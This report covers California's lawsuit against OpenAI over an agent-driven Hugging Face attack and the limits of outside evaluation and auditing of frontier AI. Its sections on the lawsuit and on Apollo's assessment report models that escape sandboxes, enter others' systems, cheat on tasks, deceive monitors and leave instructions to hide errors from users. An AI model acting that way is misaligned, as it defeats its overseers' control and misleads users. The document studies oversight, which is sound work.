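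The lawsuit concerns OpenAI's statements as well as its conduct. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the filing as alleging "misleading statements to consumers and the public". The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. He alleges that OpenAI trained models that cheat on tasks and try to deceive their monitors, and that its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" hide the full extent of the problem.

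IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about the safety of its development and testing and by letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. That law forbids "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The second is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people.

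These are allegations, and no court has ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, says the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He adds that OpenAI has published technical and independent reports on the attack and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta describes the attack as one of 80 known incidents, but IBTimes UK explains that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that these were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

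Neither the Associated Press nor AFP identifies the statements that the state considers misleading, so their accounts do not show whether any system card is at issue. A ruling could affect every developer's system cards if it concerns a published test result or risk rating, but it would have little effect on how companies report tests if it concerns only a broad promise to put safety first.

California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. The total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. Eighty violations would cost each defendant $200,000, while a million would cost $2.5 billion.

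The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has its own inquiry into AI developers. An inquiry is a way to gather facts and does not establish that any company misled anyone.

Legal action could make safety statements more honest, because a company that knows a court may read its internal records has a reason to keep its public claims consistent with them. It could also make the statements vaguer, if lawyers advise developers to replace failure rates with words such as "low".

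## What independent evaluation adds and what limits it

An outside evaluator can examine confidential evidence before a release and tell the public what that evidence supports, whereas a court can usually make a developer hand over its records only after something has gone wrong. An evaluation is independent if the developer does not control the evaluators and cannot veto their findings. Most arrangements AI companies made with outsiders in 2026 meet only part of that definition.

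Developers say they want outside evaluation. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading developers, it can help confirm a company's safety claims, bring in different methods and add expertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside assessors also protect against "self-confirmation". Staff who have spent months on a model and want it to pass can easily stop looking for faults too soon.

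### Testing, verifying and auditing

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage and compared it with other OpenAI models. Apollo's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a "substantially higher risk" of catastrophic scheming than those models did. This finding is useful, but it could be true even if all the models were dangerous.

A verifier starts from a developer's claim. To check Anthropic's figure for how rarely Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions in internal use, for example, the verifier would need the company's logs. New tests of Opus 5 would not be enough to check it, because the claim is about what happened inside the company.

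An auditor examines the company that develops the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which outsiders use confidential evidence to verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover how the company uses models internally, protects their weights and makes safety decisions. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", which are conclusions about the whole drawn from examining one part. For example, a thorough test of how well OpenAI's agents write code would not have revealed that they could escape their sandbox.

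The paper's main argument for more auditing is hard to fault, even though several of its many co-authors work for Apollo, METR or Transluce, which would probably get some of that work. Some safety evidence has to stay confidential, and the only people who can currently read it have an interest in the conclusion.

### The four Assurance Levels

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence an audit can give.

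| Level | What the auditor examines | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system | Much of what the company says about it | Whether that system appears to have certain properties |
| AAL-2 | More confidential information, and risks across the company | Less of what the company says | How well the company as a whole handles its risks, assuming it has not seriously deceived the auditor |
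| AAL-3 | A still wider range of the company's systems, processes and risks | Few assumptions | Similar conclusions to AAL-2 with more confidence, but still without ruling out serious deception |
| AAL-4 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Nothing that would let the company hide a serious deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything significant |

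Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. Evidence at the higher levels could include a model's internals, records of how the company trained it, staff interviews and minutes of safety decisions.

"Frontier AI Auditing" describes AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet technically or organisationally feasible. The difficulty is clearest at AAL-4. Finding nothing wrong in a company's training logs tells an auditor little unless the logs are complete, and a dishonest company would remove the incriminating entries before handing them over. Records of computing use might reveal the omission. Suppose a company's chips ran for a total of 10 million hours last year, but the training runs and other work it disclosed account for only 9 million.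 The company would have to explain the other million, but the auditor would first need to verify the 10 million figure.

Some tools could help an auditor check such things without seeing trade secrets. A secure enclave is a sealed computing environment in which an outsider can analyse private data without taking a copy. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Charnock and colleagues expect these tools will have to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale. Secure enclaves also still require all parties to be online at once.

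Few people can carry out independent evaluations, and NPR reports that only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation scheme for auditors and an oversight body that can revoke accreditation. Until AAL-4 is feasible, every outside assessment will depend partly on the company's honesty.

### Four days with Astra

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra over five business days before the model's release. It cut down its assessment to fit, but then got only four days. AEF-1, a standard from a group of evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations and says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

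SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard under which evaluators are asked to disclose the conditions they worked under and any conflicts of interest. METR and Transluce have also used it. The standard lets readers see when an evaluator had little time, though it doesn't give the evaluator more.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo and AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

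Lack of time mostly weakens reassuring results, because a tester who finds nothing in four days might have found something with a fifth day to fix the software. Developers want to cite these reassuring results when they release a model.

Testers are limited by access as well as time. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal information, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With white-box access, a tester can see all of the model's internals and train it further. If an answer appears once in 10,000 tries, a black-box tester may need tens of thousands of tries to see it, whereas a grey-box tester may be able to estimate its probability from far fewer.

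Developers have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. An evaluator with deep access could leak a way round the safety filters, or pass one company's methods to another while testing both. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks as other industries do, through measures such as temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and on-site reading rooms.

### Two reviews inside OpenAI

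METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was one of the first times outsiders worked inside OpenAI. Two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit carried it out. They initially had two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If the three had divided up the 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and each had read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each item.

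They gave much of the analysis to AI agents instead, and warned in their report that the agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Their review still gave the public an estimate of how many agents had joined the attack, but its reliance on AI makes it an odd check on AI.

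METR and Redwood Research also each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to code, documents and some technical staff, and they found several weaknesses OpenAI had not known about. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them computers they could not take off the premises. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed.

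These terms may have been acceptable for a first attempt, since OpenAI learned about weaknesses and could fix them. But readers of the summary cannot tell how serious the removed passages were. METR and Redwood said they expect more transparency in future.

### Accenture and the forum's conditions

In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced what NPR calls the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, in which outsiders work inside the company for a time. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture and promised Accenture's evaluators employee-like access. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's products in large companies. If Accenture's evaluators found that Claude was unsafe, their colleagues would have a harder time promoting it.

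The possible conflict of interest does not show that the evaluators will be lenient with Anthropic. Large consulting firms often have rules to keep one team's interests from influencing another team's work. But neither Anthropic's nor Accenture's press release mentioned the possible conflict. When NPR asked about it, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture only pointed to the press releases.

On 18 September, more than 100 people published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories set out five conditions:

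1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. An AI company should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and their payment must not depend on what they find.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and findings, and should be able to speak to the company's board. Redaction should be temporary and should protect only things such as trade secrets, privacy and public safety.
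4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding, if their findings are unflattering.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. This includes private conversations with staff.

Accenture's arrangement appears to meet much of the fifth condition but to fail the first, unless its other business with Anthropic is too small to be significant. Nonprofit evaluators are more independent but often get less access.

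### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic and give embedded evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (saved versions of a model from partway through training).

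| Organisation | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact evidence |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One training run; the two sides have not settled the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors |
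| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests are good enough and cover enough | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Goodfire's role looks more like technical help than an outside check. Zvi says it resembles contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

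Apollo's assessment comes closest to verifying a safety argument, because it tests four claims that together would support the conclusion that OpenAI's models are not secretly working against it:

1. Training did not reward models for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

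The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because if a model can plan sabotage without leaving readable signs, a log with no sabotage in it proves little. The first claim is the hardest to establish, since subversion could be rewarded in a part of training that Apollo does not see. There is some reason to look for subversion, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports OpenAI's finding that, during its training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users.

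Apollo will see relevant code and data, along with records of training runs that show the model's reasoning and the rewards it received. It can also send its own requests to checkpoints. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad.

Apollo will publish two reports, one on the incentives in training and one on the other three claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but again it cannot ask for a removal because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, which the evaluators of the monitoring system could not do in the summer.

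A stricter rule applies to what Apollo learns from conversations with OpenAI employees. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it another way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo can confirm this from the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. If it can't, and OpenAI declines to attest to it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it could also keep a true and important statement from the public.

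By these terms, OpenAI cannot veto Apollo's conclusions, but it has considerable control over how much evidence readers see for them.

### The dispute over employee-level access

Critics pointed out that OpenAI's terms were narrower than Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so such an employee can't use this route to report a problem quietly.

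METR had proposed a broader assessment in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the planned one would be "less expansive". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, quotes METR as saying that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Zvi adds that none of the four will check the most basic thing, whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

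OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the safety claims under review.

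The disagreement became public again in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI was interpreting the assessment as covering only part of the training of one model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access OpenAI planned to give, and that he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still open. According to Chen, assessors have access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, its transcripts, the monitors and staff, and Apollo can ask for more.

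Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell exactly where the limit is. But if Meinke's description is right, Apollo's first claim has a serious problem, because examining one stage of one model's training can't show that OpenAI's training in general does not reward subversion. Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

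The access clearly falls short of what Altman promised. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and could not read the company's messages would find it hard to do their job. But Apollo can examine rewards and reasoning from unreleased models, which no customer can do, and its head of research felt able to complain in public while negotiating. Even an inconclusive report would be useful if it made clear what Apollo needed and did not get.

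The dispute also shows how little bargaining power evaluators have. The chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff both signed the September letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, their organisations accepted terms that fall short of the letter's fifth condition, and Transluce said its assessment was not comparable to employee-level access. Refusing would have left them with no access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms".

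### The dismissed researchers

OpenAI's choice of which employees may talk to assessors matters more because the company dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni. According to Zvi, they were closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI dismissed them ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately while collaborating with outside safety researchers.

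All three see the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say that the arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide things. Balesni recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

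The public has heard far more of the researchers' account than of OpenAI's, so the dismissals are hard to judge. A company that shares secrets with evaluators needs its staff to follow rules about what they share. If the three broke those rules, OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to dismiss them.

But even justified dismissals could make other employees less frank with an assessor, because an engineer can't easily know beforehand which helpful remarks the company will later consider inappropriate. The forum's fourth condition would not solve this, because it protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them. A company that wants credible assessments could tell its staff in writing what they may discuss and promise not to punish anyone who stays within those limits.

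### Whether developers act on what outsiders find

An outside finding makes a model safer only if somebody acts on it. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a Belfer Center study by Stephen Casper and three co-authors at Harvard, looks for public evidence that companies do. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of those findings, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might reveal a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks.

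Casper and his co-authors judged 179 findings to involve significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Governments did not do much more. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one led to binding action.

The 86% may include findings that companies quietly addressed, because a company counted as responding only if it published a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly credited the finding for it. Casper also contributed to the papers by Brundage and Charnock and signed the forum's letter, so he has already argued for giving evaluators more access. Still, the public cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix, and a company can usually say it has fixed a problem without revealing how to exploit it.

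Outsiders may be unable to check a fix that a company announces. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards that METR and Redwood found in its monitoring system, but the two organisations have not verified this. In April, after AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, OpenAI changed the safeguards and reported that its own testers could no longer get past them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that AISI could not properly test the final version. AISI's finding probably made the product safer, but users had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards they received were good enough.

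An evaluator who finds a serious weakness should get to try the same attack, and some variations on it, after the fix. Aviation, medicine and finance have formal procedures for responding to findings and following up on them, and Casper and his co-authors recommend similar ones for AI.

### Who pays the evaluators

An evaluator paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. According to Stan Ventures, a marketing company that summarised OpenAI's terms, OpenAI offers assessors funding or subsidised computing and says that payment never depends on positive results. This rules out the crudest kind of pressure, but the evaluator may still hope to be invited to assess the next model.

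METR does not take payment from AI companies or their employees, but it does get free access to the companies' products. It has acknowledged that this access and its work with unreleased models encourage a "cordial relationship" with the companies. It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with AI company employees. To its credit, METR disclosed all this. It now has a policy on conflicts of interest.

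Some of these ties are hard to avoid. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies. An evaluator with no connections might also not know where to look for problems.

Charity is one alternative to company money, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and insufficient. The paper proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start. No single company could then cut off an evaluator it disliked. But the forum belongs to the developers, who might still collectively prefer lenient evaluators, so the fund would work better if somebody else chose who received the money.

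Brundage and colleagues suggest further protections. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, and people moving between an auditor and a developer would wait a set period first. Standard terms would stop a company from choosing an auditor because it asks fewer questions. These rules cost little compared with training a frontier model, and companies could adopt most of them before any law requires it.

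### What the law requires

NPR reported in the autumn of 2026 that no law yet required AI companies to let outsiders evaluate their models. The European Union comes closest to requiring it, as developers who sign its code of practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The code says that "appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but not what these involve.

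Charnock and colleagues suggest how to interpret three standards for evaluators' access to a model. Black-box access with minimal information would count as best practice, and might be enough for a minor update. Grey-box access with substantial information would count as state of the art, for models with a significant jump in ability. White-box access with comprehensive information would be the innovative standard, and might suit a model whose release depends on the evaluation. If regulators adopted this reading, a company that only let evaluators send requests to a powerful new model for a few days could not call that access state of the art.

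The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, lets it appoint independent experts and requires developers to give technical access to their models. Proceedings under the same rules can end in a fine. Commenting on the draft in April, the Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed its provisions for access to weights, hosting infrastructure and everything that a company's own employees can access. Altman promised similar technical access, but a regulator with these rights can require it.

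In the United States, the main commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could hire an evaluator to study one narrow question for six weeks and claim to have kept this promise. OpenAI says that its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

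Illinois is due to go further by requiring annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit can sensibly check things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and whether staff feel free to raise concerns. It is too infrequent to check each model. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining periodic audits with reviews after a major release or serious incident, and with automatic monitoring of things that change daily.

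### What independence cannot repair

Even an honest evaluator with full access has to rely on existing tests. Anka Reuel told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. For example, if a model can detect an alignment test, it may do so whether the developer or an outside evaluator runs it.

How much an outside evaluation adds depends on its method. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten has a serious fault, and that a developer's test catches such faults 70% of the time and never fails a sound model. If a model passes, the chance that it has the fault drops from 10% to about 3.2%. If an outside team repeats the same test and misses the same faults, the chance stays at 3.2%, and the team has only confirmed that the developer reported the result correctly. If the team instead uses a different test that is equally accurate and misses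 faults independently of the first, a second pass lowers the chance to about 1%. Evaluators should therefore be free to design their own tests and have enough time to do it.

Independence does not make rare failures easier to find either, because the rule of three limits an outside team's tests as much as the developer's. Embedded assessors can look for rare failures in the much larger records of training and internal use, but they have to trust monitors or AI agents to read most of those records.

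A sound conclusion can also go out of date. If OpenAI keeps releasing models as quickly as it did in the autumn, it will replace at least one of them before Apollo finishes its four-month assessment. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model, or to the software around it, can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when an assumption no longer holds. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring shows why this is necessary. They assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, but OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, and the public summary came out three months later.
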